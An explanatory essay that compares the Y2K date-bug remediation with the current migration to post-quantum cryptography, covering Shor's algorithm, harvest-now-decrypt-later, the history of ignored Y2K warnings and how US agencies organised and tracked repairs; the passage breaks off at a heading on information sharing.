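# Preparing for Y2K and for quantum code-breaking: technical work against a known and an unknown deadline

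## The two problems and how their deadlines differ

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was the risk that computer programs storing years as two digits would misread 2000 as 1900. Through the late 1990s, governments and companies searched their systems for the flaw, corrected what they found and tested the corrections, a process the industry called remediation. There was no dispute about the deadline, which was 1 January 2000.

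A second repair of this kind is under way now. Quantum computers, which calculate with the quantum states of objects such as atoms and photons, could one day break the public-key cryptography that protects web browsing, payments and software updates. Organisations are therefore replacing it with post-quantum cryptography (PQC), public-key methods that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist quantum attack. This replacement is called migration, and nobody knows its deadline. Andrew Regenscheid is a mathematician at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian standards for cryptography. When asked in NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk* how close a code-breaking quantum computer is, he answered, "We don't know."

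### The two-digit year

Programmers in the 1960s dropped the "19" from years, writing 65 for 1965, because storage was expensive and limited. Early core memory cost about a dollar per bit, and a standard punched card held 80 characters. Programmers kept using two-digit years after storage became cheaper and more plentiful.

It did no harm as long as every date fell in the same century. Take a pension program that works out a person's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1965 it computes 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, which is right. A year later it computes

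00 − 65 = −65

when the answer should be 35. What happens next depends on the program. One may stop with an error. Another, which stores ages without a minus sign, carries on and treats a 35-year-old as a 65-year-old who is due a pension. Programs that calculated interest or checked expiry dates used much the same subtraction.

Programs that processed future dates ran into the Y2K problem before 2000, so the exact deadline applied only to programs that worked only with current dates. In 1997, a grocer's ten cash registers crashed repeatedly on credit cards that expired in 2000, and the first Y2K lawsuit followed.

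Any single line of code was easy to fix. A programmer could store all four digits of the year, or keep two and give the program a rule for guessing the century (date windowing). Most of the work was finding every place where a calculation used a date.

### Public-key cryptography

The quantum problem concerns encryption, which scrambles a message with a key, a secret number. In symmetric encryption, both sides use the same key. Most encrypted data on the internet uses this method because it is fast. But a shopper's browser and a shop's server, for example, must end up with the same secret key even though they have had no previous contact and anyone may be listening to the line between them.

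Public-key cryptography solves this with calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone has shown, very hard to undo on an ordinary computer. In a small example, a browser and server openly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. The browser picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The server does the same with its own secret number, 15, and sends 19. The browser then raises 19 to the power 6, the server raises 8 to the power 15, and both divide by 23 to get a remainder of 2, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper who has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19 would have to work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. That is easy to find by trial and error with numbers this small, but ordinary computers have no practical way to do it when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

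Mathematicians call the eavesdropper's task the discrete logarithm problem. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a version of this problem with points on a curve instead of remainders, which allows much shorter keys. RSA, the other main system, relies on the fact that a computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly but takes far longer to recover them from the product.

These methods have two uses. One is key establishment, the exchange described above, in which two parties agree on a secret key for encrypting their traffic. The other is digital signing, which proves mathematically who issued a message, program or certificate. The signer computes a signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Browsers use signatures to tell a bank's server from an impostor's, and phones use them to accept updates only from their manufacturer.

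An attacker who breaks key establishment can read private traffic, while one who breaks signatures can pose as someone else. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warns that an attacker who breaks signatures could slip malware into a computer's core systems. A forged signature is useful mainly from the day the attacker can make one, because it can't be used to log in to a bank in the past. But an attacker who breaks key establishment can also read traffic recorded before the break.

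### What Shor's algorithm does

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at AT&T, found a way for a quantum computer to do both of the hard calculations quickly. As Shor explained in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, the machine factors a number indirectly, by finding a repeating pattern from which the factors can be calculated.

Shor's own small example factors 33 using the powers of 5. Divided by 33, these powers leave the remainders 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then the sequence repeats, so the period is 10. Half of 10 is 5, and the fifth remainder is 23. Subtracting 1 gives 22. The largest number that divides both 22 and 33 is 11, which is a factor of 33.

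The method works because 23² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33, so 33 must divide 23² − 1 = 22 × 24. Neither 22 nor 24 is a multiple of 33, so each contains one of 33's two prime factors. The method sometimes fails, either because the period is odd or because the halfway remainder is one less than the number being factored. One then tries a starting number other than 5. For a product of two different odd primes, which is what RSA uses, at least half of the possible starting numbers succeed.

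Only the step of finding the period needs a quantum computer. For an RSA number, the period can be hundreds of digits long, so writing out the remainders is impractical. A quantum register can hold a superposition, which is a weighted combination of a vast number of exponents, and the machine computes the remainders for all of them together. Reading the register at that point would return one random value and destroy the rest, so Shor's algorithm first applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform. This makes the weights of most values cancel, while those that fit the period reinforce one another. With 256 possible readings and a period of 10, for example, the likely readings cluster around multiples of 25.6 (256 divided by 10). An ordinary computer can work out the period from such a reading, though the quantum step may need to be repeated a few times.

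The gain in speed is enormous. To factor a number *n*, Shor's quantum step count grows as

(log *n*)² (log log *n*) (log log log *n*),

a little faster than the square of the number of digits. The best classical method Shor could cite, the number field sieve, grows as

exp(*c* (log *n*)^(1/3) (log log *n*)^(2/3))

for some constant *c*, which eventually outruns any fixed power of the number of digits. Against an ordinary computer, a defender can stay ahead by using longer keys. Against Shor's algorithm, doubling the length of the key multiplies the attacker's steps by only a little more than four. A closely related procedure solves discrete logarithms, so elliptic curves fall along with RSA.

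Symmetric encryption has no such pattern to exploit. The best-known quantum attack on it is Grover's algorithm, which speeds up plain guessing. Where an ordinary computer would try *N* keys, Grover's method needs about √*N* steps. A 128-bit key would therefore take about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, and doubling the key length to 256 bits would bring the number back to about 2¹²⁸. In *Harvest Now, Decrypt Later*, a blog post for the security vendor Entrust, Beveridge and Butcher (2023) reported NIST's position that the 192-bit and 256-bit versions of AES, the standard symmetric cipher, are good for another couple of decades. Lengthening keys is a modest change, but most systems obtain their symmetric keys through public-key methods, and an attacker who breaks those methods can get the key and decrypt the data however strong the cipher is.

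### The machine and the recordings

Shor wrote at the time that nobody knew how to build a quantum computer. The chief obstacles were that quantum states decay through contact with their surroundings and that each operation must be extremely precise. Both problems get worse as the machine grows. People have since built quantum computers, but Regenscheid describes the present ones as much too small and unstable to threaten cryptography. That would take a *cryptographically relevant quantum computer* (CRQC), one large and reliable enough to break the public-key cryptography in use today. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified systems, expects a CRQC to undermine both key exchange and signatures, according to guidance quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

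An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and read it once a CRQC exists, a tactic known as harvest now, decrypt later. The recording includes the public half of the key exchange (the 8 and the 19 of the toy example), from which Shor's algorithm recovers the key. A medical record that crosses the internet in 2026 and has to stay private until 2056 is therefore exposed to any CRQC built in those thirty years, even if the hospital replaces its cryptography in 2027.

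Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reproduces an NSA warning of 2 December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. Outsiders can hardly check the claim, because copying data leaves the original in place, but it would be surprising if no intelligence service did it. The physicist Shohini Ghose therefore says that "Q-Day", the popular name for the day a CRQC arrives, "is, in a sense, in the past" (quoted in Caballar, 2026, *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?*, published by IBM).

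### Five points of comparison

The migration to quantum-resistant cryptography differs from Y2K on the points that matter most for planning, although people who work on it often cite Y2K as a precedent.

| | Y2K | Quantum code-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone know the date? | Yes: 1 January 2000, and earlier for programs that handled future dates | No |
| Did engineers know the fix at the start? | Yes: store the full year, or supply the missing century | No: researchers had to develop replacements and try to break them |
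| Is failure visible? | Usually: wrong dates, rejected cards, crashed programs | Often not: an attacker can read in silence |
| Does harm reach back to earlier data? | No | Yes for recorded messages; mostly no for signatures |
| Is there an adversary? | No | Yes |

Forecasts for the arrival of a CRQC range from a few years to several decades. In December 2026 a second source of uncertainty appeared, unrelated to quantum hardware. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Even so, both companies moved their own migrations up from several years away to the first half of 2027, and NIST (2026)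 urged other organisations to accelerate theirs.

The companies have not named the affected methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) gathered what outsiders had pieced together. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusts that one such curve was "broken," which to cryptographers can mean something well short of a practical attack. If this inference and this hearsay are right, some systems have a deadline that does not depend on a quantum computer.

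Programmers knew how to fix Y2K, so the problem was one of labour. The quantum problem first required research, and NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's discovery. Y2K fixes were also easier to test, because a team could set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and watch what happened. No one can test the new cryptography against a CRQC, as the industry analyst Jon Brown points out in TechTarget's *Is post-quantum cryptography the next Y2K?*. (Brown's firm has business ties to technology vendors, but this point does not depend on anyone's product.) Cryptographers can only look for mathematical attacks and grow more confident as the attempts fail, which gives weaker assurance than a successful test run of a payroll system.

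Unlike the Y2K deadline, the quantum deadline could well pass without most defenders knowing. In January 2000 some web pages showed the year as 19100, and anyone could see the mistake and report it. The first CRQC could well be secret, because a government that could read its rivals' traffic would take care to hide that ability. Soghoian observes that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War.

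EFF calls Y2K "not a perfect analogy" mainly because attackers can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have a quantum computer. A company that repaired its payroll program in December 1999 was as safe as one that repaired it in 1995. But each year of delay in upgrading encryption adds another year of traffic that no later upgrade can protect, so key establishment is the more urgent half of the migration for anyone with long-lived secrets.

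Defenders can also share less with one another when they face an adversary. Describing a Y2K bug did not make it more dangerous, and in October 1998 the US Congress passed a law to encourage companies to exchange information about Y2K problems, fixes and test results. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods because publication would help attackers as well. This leaves the people who have to decide what to replace first with less information. Soghoian fears a rushed, Y2K-style upgrade without the years of planning and testing that Y2K had.

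### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In a joint statement of 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices described recent advances in AI as bringing the most significant and rapid technological transformation since the industrial revolution. The date of transformative AI is uncertain partly because no single test would mark its arrival the way factoring a full-sized RSA number would mark the arrival of a CRQC. The date depends on how fast the technology improves and how fast people reorganise their work around it. AI that helps with AI research could greatly speed up the improvement without speeding up the reorganisation.

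## Why Y2K warnings went unheeded from 1958 to the mid-1990s

A few programmers noticed the problem with two-digit years in the 1950s, and from 1971 they warned about it in print. Most organisations began repairs only in the second half of the 1990s. The warnings were easy to understand and nobody doubted that 2000 would come, so neither confusion nor doubt about the date explains the delay.

### From Bemer to "Doomsday 2000"

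Robert Bemer, a programmer at IBM, noticed the problem in 1958 while helping a group of Mormons to computerise genealogical records. In a family tree that spans centuries, "57" could mean 1757 or 1857. Time's *The History And The Hype* (1999) credits Bemer with the remedy, a feature of the business programming language COBOL called the picture clause, which lets programmers state how many characters an item of data takes up. COBOL programmers could therefore give the year four digits, but few did.

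In 1960 Bemer and 47 other computer scientists began lobbying for the four-digit year, according to a timeline in Time. The White House told the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) to settle the matter in 1967, and the bureau kept two digits under pressure from the Pentagon. *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* (1999), by the historian Robert Friedel in Invention & Technology, explains that IBM's System/360 mainframes, introduced in 1964, had room for four-digit years. But Honeywell was winning customers with a cheap machine that imitated an older IBM model, so IBM hurried to make the System/360 imitate that model too. Customers could then keep their old programs, along with the two-digit years in them.

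By 1970 Bemer was at General Electric, where he drafted a directive ordering a survey of every date field in one division's files and software. The survey would have produced the kind of inventory that Y2K teams had to compile in a hurry in the late 1990s, but its purpose was to put dates in year, month, day order. Bemer's own format was YYMMDD, with a two-digit year. That matched a draft standard that American National Standards Committee X3 had published for comment in January 1970, which prescribed two digits and allowed four where an application needed them. An international draft from the same months preferred four. When Bemer wrote to *Science* that August, he argued that the wrong order added about a million dollars a year to the cost of sorting files. He could point to that cost in 1970, but leaving out the century would cost most users nothing for thirty years.

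Bemer wrote about the century digits in dates in "What's the Date?", published in the *Honeywell Computer Journal* in 1971, and again in "Time and the Computer", published in *Interface Age* in 1979. The magazine had a much wider circulation than the company journal, according to the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Robert (Bob) Bemer papers*. In the 1979 article, he warned, "Don't drop the first two digits. The program may well fail from ambiguity." The warning met with derision, according to *Time*, and Bemer retired in 1982. He returned in the 1990s to sell a Y2K repair product, according to *A Chat with Bob Bemer* (Swaine, 1998). That gave him a reason to play up his early foresight, but he had published the warning in 1979.

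Other early warnings also met with little interest. *The Origin of the Year 2000 Date Problem* (Kingsford and Dunn, 1999) describes a college student who raised the problem in a computing class in 1974. The class went silent, stunned, and then laughed. In 1983 a programmer tried to sell a date-windowing tool, and companies repeatedly turned him away. Jerome and Marilyn Murray published a book about the problem, *Computers in Crisis*, in 1984. That year a trade journalist wrote that the issue came up in conference jokes but got little serious attention. The Murrays' book found its market in 1996, when McGraw-Hill reissued it as *The Year 2000 Computing Crisis*.

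In January 1985 Spencer Bolles asked on Usenet, a network of discussion groups used mainly by universities and technology companies, about a friend's idea that computers would not accept the new date in 2000. The people who replied understood the problem and could have written the repairs, but probably few of them controlled a company's budget. Kendall (1985), in *Computer bugs in the year 2000*, pointed out that two-digit years were common in COBOL, and that some old programs were still running although their owners had lost the source code, the readable version a programmer needs to change them. Another reply described a backup tape made on 1 October 1999 and kept for four months. Its expiry date, 02/01/00, would look long past, and the computer would delete the file the next morning. Bruner (1985) recalled "with amusement" a program that could not print years after 1979 and had dated a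 1980 listing "13-SEP-7:", because the colon follows the 9 in the computer's character set.

The warning that finally spread came from Peter de Jager, a Canadian who had started work at IBM as a computer operator in the late 1970s. While starting up a banking system, he noticed that it asked for only two digits of the year, and he told his boss. In an oral history published by Columbia Engineering, he remembers the reply as "Relax, somebody will fix it by then." He stopped worrying, and for years he joked about the problem at conferences with everyone else. On 1 January 1990, an office system at his workplace that stored only one digit of the year malfunctioned. Out of curiosity, he set the clock on his own computer to just before midnight on 31 December 1999, switched the computer off and waited ten minutes. When he switched it back on, it showed a date in 1984.

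De Jager told IT World Canada that his first article on the subject, in March 1993, got little attention. In September *Computerworld*, a weekly read by the managers of corporate computer departments, published his second under the headline "Doomsday 2000", which he had not chosen. He wrote that a faulty standard would cost the computer community billions of dollars, and that the community's reluctance to face the problem was worse than the dates themselves. By 1995 he was giving more than 85 lectures a year, and IBM acknowledged the bug that year. The headline, the readership and the nearer deadline probably all helped draw attention to his warning. In 1993 the deadline was six years off, whereas Bemer had been writing twenty or thirty years ahead of it.

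### What two digits saved

The usual excuse for two-digit years is the cost of storage. Leasing a megabyte of disk space cost about $175 a month in 1963. Friedel estimates that dates made up as much as 3% of early computer data, so leaving out the "19" saved about 1% of the space. *Saving so far*, a set of lecture slides on the website of the Mexican university ITAM, adds prices for later years. For a gigabyte of data, 1% is 10 megabytes, so leaving out the digits saved the following amounts.

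| Year | Leasing 1 megabyte for a year (1995 dollars) | Saved per gigabyte per year by omitting the century |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | $10,600 | $106,000 |
| 1972 | $1,600 | $16,000 |
| 1983 | $22 | $220 |

By 1983, the yearly saving from storing two-digit years in a gigabyte of data would barely have paid a programmer for a day. Storage costs can explain why programs written in the 1960s used two-digit years, but they don't explain well why new programs still did in the 1980s and 1990s.

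Kingsford and Dunn doubt that the need to save storage explains two-digit years even in early programs. Most affected systems stored a date as six characters, which take 48 bits at the usual eight bits each. Storing the day, month and full year as binary numbers would have taken 32 bits (8 for the day, 8 for the month and 16 for the year), a third less space with the century included. Programmers of the time knew how to do this but rarely did. The industry veterans whom Kingsford and Dunn consulted said they had not thought much about the matter, and none remembered anyone choosing two digits to save space. People had written years with two digits on paper since the nineteenth century, and by Kingsford and Dunn's account, programmers carried the habit over.

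Kingsford and Dunn admit that they spoke to very few people, and others remember it differently. Alan Greenspan, who wrote programs in the 1960s and 1970s and later chaired the US Federal Reserve, said in 1998 that he had been proud of the space he saved by leaving the 19 out of years. De Jager also insisted, in *You've got to be Kidding!* (1997), that programmers had left it out deliberately. Some clearly did so to save space, but habit explains the two-digit years of later decades much better. When Kingsford and Dunn asked the developer of a faulty system built in 1997 why it had two-digit years, the developer said that the dates "just looked alright".

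Habit also helps explain how people could notice the missing digits without seeing a danger. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia, noticed them in the late 1960s and thought nothing of it. Capers Jones, a software researcher at IBM, says the company knew of the problem early, but he gave it little attention until the 1990s because software had other faults with dates.

### Programs that nobody expected to last

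Many programmers expected the problem to solve itself because they assumed someone would replace their programs long before 2000, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. De Jager told the Dutch magazine Computable that everyone at IBM knew about the problem but hardly anyone publicised it, probably for the same reason. The assumption was reasonable in the 1960s, when business computing was about ten years old and its machines were changing radically.

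Programmers' guess that their programs would be gone by 2000 looked worse with each decade. Kingsford and Dunn note that long-lived systems were already conspicuous by the late 1970s, and that in the 1980s the Australian government was still running some from the 1960s. Even when a program was replaced, the flaw could survive. When companies converted their early programs to COBOL, they often kept the data files as they were, so the new programs had to read the old two-digit dates.

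### Managers who would be gone

Another reason, de Jager wrote, was that computer staff seldom stayed with one company for more than five years and businesses rarely looked past the next annual report. A manager who paid for repairs in 1985 would have taken money from projects that customers could see, and a successor would have benefited.

Job turnover surely mattered, but some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. In the 1970s several US defence organisations and car makers stored only the last digit of the year, so their programs were bound to fail by 1980 at the latest. Many of the managers responsible must still have been in their jobs when that happened. Kingsford and Dunn also observe that people who change jobs take their knowledge with them, so a mobile workforce should have spread the warning. They cite a quality inspector at a site with 200 computer staff in the mid-1990s.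 In six months she reviewed 90% of the work planned there, and nobody, including her, mentioned the year 2000.

Stuart Umpleby, who studied the social side of Y2K at George Washington University, found that even after managers understood the danger, they often went through a period of denial before acting.

### Discounting a repair due in 1999

There is a more respectable case for waiting, which is that money spent later costs less. Suppose that a company in 1970 knows it will need a one-dollar repair in 1999, and that it can earn 8% a year on its money. The sum it must set aside in 1970 is

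1 ÷ 1.08²⁹ ≈ 1 ÷ 9.3 ≈ $0.11.

Spending a full dollar on the repair in 1970 would have tied up 89 cents unnecessarily, because the present value of making the same repair later was only 11 cents. That value rose to 34 cents in 1985 and 63 cents in 1993, so the case for waiting weakened every year even if nothing else changed.

In 1999 the New York Review of Books reported at least one economist's argument that two digits would have been the rational choice in the 1950s even if everyone had foreseen the repairs, because the early savings had so long to grow. The ITAM slides estimate that omitting the century saved between $1.2 million and $2 million per gigabyte from 1963 to 1992, in 1995 dollars. With a 10% annual return, those savings would have grown to between $16 million and $24 million per gigabyte, compared with a repair bill of $10 million to $50 million for an organisation. One organisation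 estimated that it had saved over $100 million if its storage had averaged 10 gigabytes over the thirty years.

These sums overstate the savings from two-digit years. Only savings from the 1960s had time to grow twelvefold at 10% a year, but very few organisations can have had a gigabyte of storage then, since leasing one cost about $2.1 million a year at 1963 prices. The same organisation had about 700 gigabytes by the early 1980s and 12 terabytes by the mid-1990s, so most of its storage dated from years when the missing digits were worth little. Kingsford and Dunn's objection also applies, since binary dates would have saved more space and left no missing century to repair.

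The early 1980s make a better test, because by then the organisation had the data. At the 1983 price, storing years as two digits across its 700 gigabytes saved about $154,000 a year. Its storage then grew about as fast as prices fell, so the yearly saving would have stayed roughly level. Sixteen years of such savings, discounted at 8% to 1983, come to about $1.4 million. A repair bill of $10 million to $50 million in 1999, discounted in the same way, comes to between $2.9 million and $14.6 million. The comparison is rough because part of that bill was for programs older than 1983, but on these numbers the savings from two-digit years no longer covered the repair bill.

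Putting off the repair of an existing program made sense in 1970 if the repair bill grew by less than 8% a year, but the bill grew because people kept writing new programs with the same flaw. If the work increased tenfold by 1999, a one-dollar repair became a ten-dollar repair, worth $1.07 in 1970 when discounted at 8% a year. Fixing the first program at once and writing the others correctly would then have been slightly cheaper. *The Year 2000 Problem* (Cappel and Kappelman, 1997) reports that Consolidated Edison, the New York power company, had an estimated 24 million affected lines of code by 1997. De Jager gives the industry's rule of thumb for repairs as a dollar a line.

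Discounting also assumes that somebody sets aside the 11 cents. A company that spent its savings in 1970 still owed the full dollar in 1999. Discounting can justify some of the early delay, but it doesn't explain why people waited, because hardly anyone did the calculation, if Kingsford and Dunn's veterans are typical.

### Those who met 2000 early

Some organisations did act decades early. A program that calculates dates thirty years ahead reaches 2000 in 1970, and banks and insurers began to encounter such dates in the 1960s. Many of them made the affected systems handle four-digit years. Cappel and Kappelman give the example of a bank that can't sell a thirty-year mortgage starting in 1996 because its program uses two-digit years and calculates the length as minus 70 years.

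Brokers began working on the problem in the 1980s, mostly because they handled bonds that matured after 2000. By 1987 the New York Stock Exchange had reportedly spent more than $20 million on it and hired 100 programmers. The US Social Security Administration, which works with dates many years apart, began in 1989. Like other organisations, these had faced expensive storage in the 1960s and turnover among managers. They acted earlier because the flaw disrupted their existing work, so repairs brought an immediate benefit.

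Early experience with the Y2K flaw did not spread far. According to one 1998 estimate, only about one system in twenty had been free of it. Even a company that encountered the problem could mistake it for an isolated nuisance. In the late 1980s a British retailer, probably Marks & Spencer, received tinned meat with a use-by date of 01/00. Its computer read the date as January 1900 and rejected both that delivery and the next one the company ordered.

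Because the date was known, people could test for the problem in advance. De Jager tested his own computer in ten minutes, and in 1993 staff at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, set their clocks forward to 2000 and saw the missile alert system crash. But everyone also knew exactly how long they could leave the problem alone. De Jager's boss did nothing because he had correctly counted the years remaining.

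Companies also could not work out when to start from the date alone, because that depended on how long the work would take, which few of them knew. De Jager calculated that one person who spent a second on each of 100 million lines of code, a common amount for a large company, would need more than 13 years just to look at them. In the summer of 1996, the year governments began to organise their own repairs, the Society for Information Management surveyed organisations and judged that about a third were making reasonable progress and another third were heading for disaster. Companies that did begin needed three to six months, and sometimes longer, to find out how much code they had.

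## How the Y2K repair was organised

For many US government agencies, the Y2K repair was the largest computing project they had ever run. In September 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the agencies for Congress, published *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, a common plan that divided the repair into five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. The plan came late, since agencies were due to finish renovation by mid-1998. Only 12 of the 24 largest agencies had finished assessing their systems by the end of August 1997, and the other 12 accounted for about 70% of the expected cost.

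### The five phases

Awareness meant getting the head of an agency to back the work, appoint a programme manager and pay for an office. Without that backing, a computing department could not take money from other projects or make other departments cooperate. This phase held up some of the largest programmes. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), GAO's review of what the government had learned, reports that in January 1998 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, still had no central Y2K management and no schedule. The Defense Department dated its turning point to August 1998, when the Secretary of Defense ordered its leaders to treat Y2K as a major threat to military readiness.

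In the assessment phase, agencies listed their systems and recorded who owned each one, which systems it exchanged data with and whether anyone still had the source code. They then ranked the systems by how much harm a failure would do and how soon it would come. According to John Koskinen, who led the federal effort from 1998, no agency had a complete inventory of its computing before Y2K. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *6th Quarterly Report* (1998) found that the Department of Energy had still not identified all its critical systems in August 1998. Chips inside security doors, heating systems and medical equipment could also hold dates. Chip makers did not closely track which products used their chips, and equipment makers often did not know whether the chips they had bought could handle 2000.

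Renovation meant repairing a system, replacing it or switching it off. In early 1998 agencies were repairing 45% of their systems and replacing about 15%, according to Route Fifty's *OMB pushes year 2000 cost estimate up by $785 million* (1998). A repair to one system could break another. If an agency began sending four-digit years to a bank whose programs expected two digits, those programs would misread the file. Programmers therefore wrote "bridges", small programs that converted dates as they passed between systems.

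Validation took the longest. Programmers tested each program alone, then with related programs, then as part of a whole system, and finally with real data. GAO expected this testing to take more than a year and use over half the budget. In August 1998, agencies had changed the code in 71% of the critical systems they were repairing, but had tested and returned to service only 37%. The FAA had renovated 59% of its critical systems, tested 10% and put 3% back into use.

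Testing could itself cause failures. In February 1999, a technician at the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania mistakenly changed the date on a computer in use instead of a test computer. The station's computers crashed, and staff took about seven hours to restore them.

During implementation, agencies put repaired systems back into daily use, sometimes running them alongside the old ones until staff trusted the results. GAO estimated that formal testing finds 80% to 90% of the errors in software and that the rest are found in use. An agency that finished in December 1999 would have encountered many of the remaining errors in January, along with any Y2K faults it had missed.

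### Four digits or a cut-off year

The cleaner of the two main repairs was to expand the date to include a four-digit year. For example, 31 December 1996 changed from 961231 to 19961231, which made the century explicit. But this also made the record two characters longer and moved everything after the date by two places, so a customer's balance that had started at the 41st character now started at the 43rd. Programmers therefore had to convert the stored files, change every program that read them (including programs that didn't use the date), and test them all together.

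Some old databases had no room for longer records. Programmers could still fit the century into six characters by using three for the number of years since 1900 and three for the day of the year. For example, 26 June 1997, the 177th day of the year, changes from 970626 to 097177. The scheme works until the end of 2899.

Date windowing left the stored dates alone. The programmer chose a cut-off year and added a rule that supplied the century whenever the program compared dates or calculated with them. With a cut-off of 50, the rule is

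00 to 49 → 2000 to 2049

50 to 99 → 1950 to 1999.

The pension program computed an age of −65 in 2000 for someone born in 1965. With the rule, it reads 00 as 2000 and 65 as 1965, and gets the correct age, 35.

The same rule misreads every date before 1950 or after 2049. A birth year of 1948 is stored as 48 and read as 2048, so in 2000 the program computes an age of −48. A 30-year mortgage signed in 2025 ends in 2055, which is stored as 55 and read as 1955. A programmer could choose a lower cut-off for birth dates and a higher one for loans, or move the cut-off forward each year. But no cut-off works for a file whose dates span more than a century, and two programs with different cut-offs can read the same record differently. For example, a program with a cut-off of 30 reads 40 as 1940, while one with a cut-off of 50 reads it as 2040.

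Windowing needed only small patches and less testing, so it cost much less. *New Scientist* put its share at 80% of all Y2K repairs, according to Joho the Blog's *Y2K's 1% solution* (2020), though such a figure can only be rough. People who chose it generally expected someone to replace the programs before the window closed, just as programmers in the 1960s had expected theirs to be replaced before 2000.

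### Cut-offs that expired in 2020

Some programmers chose a cut-off of 20, so their systems read two-digit years as falling between 1920 and 2019. The programmer Jef Poskanzer, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* (2020), described this as a common repair and said that some of these systems were still running in 2020 and had gone back to 1920. Microsoft's Excel 95 used the same window.

On 1 January 2020 thousands of cash registers made by the Polish company Novitus could not print receipts, and the wrestling game *WWE 2K20* stopped working. The game's developer released a fix within a day. *The Pull of the Present* (2020) quotes *New Scientist*'s report of both failures. Splunk, which sells software for searching computer logs, had a related fault in a file of date patterns that recognised two-digit years only up to 19. Splunk told customers who had not installed the correction in time to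 reload their data.

Y2K repairs may not have caused all of these failures. New York's parking meters stopped accepting cards in the same week. City officials said the payment software had an end date of 1 January 2020 that the manufacturer had never changed, though press reports blamed another expired window. *Is the Y2K bug alive after all* (2020), by the computer security company Sophos, argues that the cause may have had nothing to do with the century.

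The known failures of 2020 were minor, which suggests that windowing was a reasonable choice for most programs. Other windows will end later. IBM's operating system for business computers, IBM i, reads two-digit years as 1940 to 2039, and in 2022 IBM added an option to use 1970 to 2069 instead.

### Targets and grades

Agencies sent OMB their first progress reports in 1997. No agency said it was behind schedule, according to *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule* (Ferris, 1997), although only 21% of systems were ready. Agencies had listed 7,649 systems as mission-critical, meaning they could not do their main work without them. In its next quarterly report, OMB began sorting agencies into three tiers and put four in the bottom tier for showing too little evidence of progress. Because agencies were still reporting on themselves, they also brought in independent checkers, who found that some systems listed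 as ready were not.

In November 1997 Senator Robert Bennett urged President Clinton to put one person in charge. Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998 and made John Koskinen its chair. Koskinen (1998) recalled in *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* that he had been OMB's deputy director for management until the previous July, so he already knew the agencies. He attended monthly management meetings at the departments in the bottom tier, and in September Vice President Gore met their heads. Outside the federal government the Council relied on persuasion. It set up more than 25 industry working groups, which worked with over 250 organisations to find out how ready each industry was.

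In early 1998 OMB brought its target for having every mission-critical system repaired, tested and back in use forward from November 1999 to March 1999. This left nine months to deal with unexpected problems instead of a few weeks. By August many agencies were planning to finish a large number of systems in the last month before the target, which worried OMB because computing projects often run late. The Secretary of Defense warned that from October the owners of some systems might lose their computing funds if they could not show progress.

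Congress put public pressure on federal agencies. Representative Stephen Horn, a California Republican, chaired the subcommittee that held the first congressional hearing on Y2K in April 1996 and began giving agencies letter grades that July. The government as a whole got a D in August 1998 and another three months later, according to Route Fifty's *As SBA finishes date code work, OMB lauds federal 2000 progress* (1998). It got a B+ on the final report card in November 1999. The Department of Energy later said the grades had caught senior managers' attention.

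Readiness and expected costs rose together in OMB's quarterly figures. Route Fifty's *Y2K grades rise, but some systems not ready* (1999) reports the figures for February and May 1999, and OMB's *11th Quarterly Report* (1999) gives the last ones before the deadline.

| Date | Mission-critical systems ready | Expected total federal cost |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% | $2.8 billion |
| August 1998 | 50% | $5.4 billion |
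| February 1999 | 79% | $6.75 billion |
| May 1999 | 93% | $8.05 billion |
| December 1999 | 99.9% | $8.38 billion |

Progress was fastest in the months before the target. The share of systems ready rose from 35% in February 1998 to 50% in August and 92% by 31 March 1999. By then, 13 of the 24 agencies had finished all their critical systems, according to testimony published by the White House (1999). If OMB had kept the November target, much of this rush would probably have come in the autumn, leaving little time for errors to surface in use.

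The percentages somewhat overstate the agencies' progress, because the list of mission-critical systems shrank from 7,649 to 6,175. Route Fifty reported in March 1998 that senior managers in several agencies had dropped systems from the list. The 6,167 systems that agencies had finished by December 1999 were only 81% of the original number. This is the harshest way to count, however, because it leaves out the less important systems, over 97% of which were also finished by then.

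### Getting companies to share what they knew

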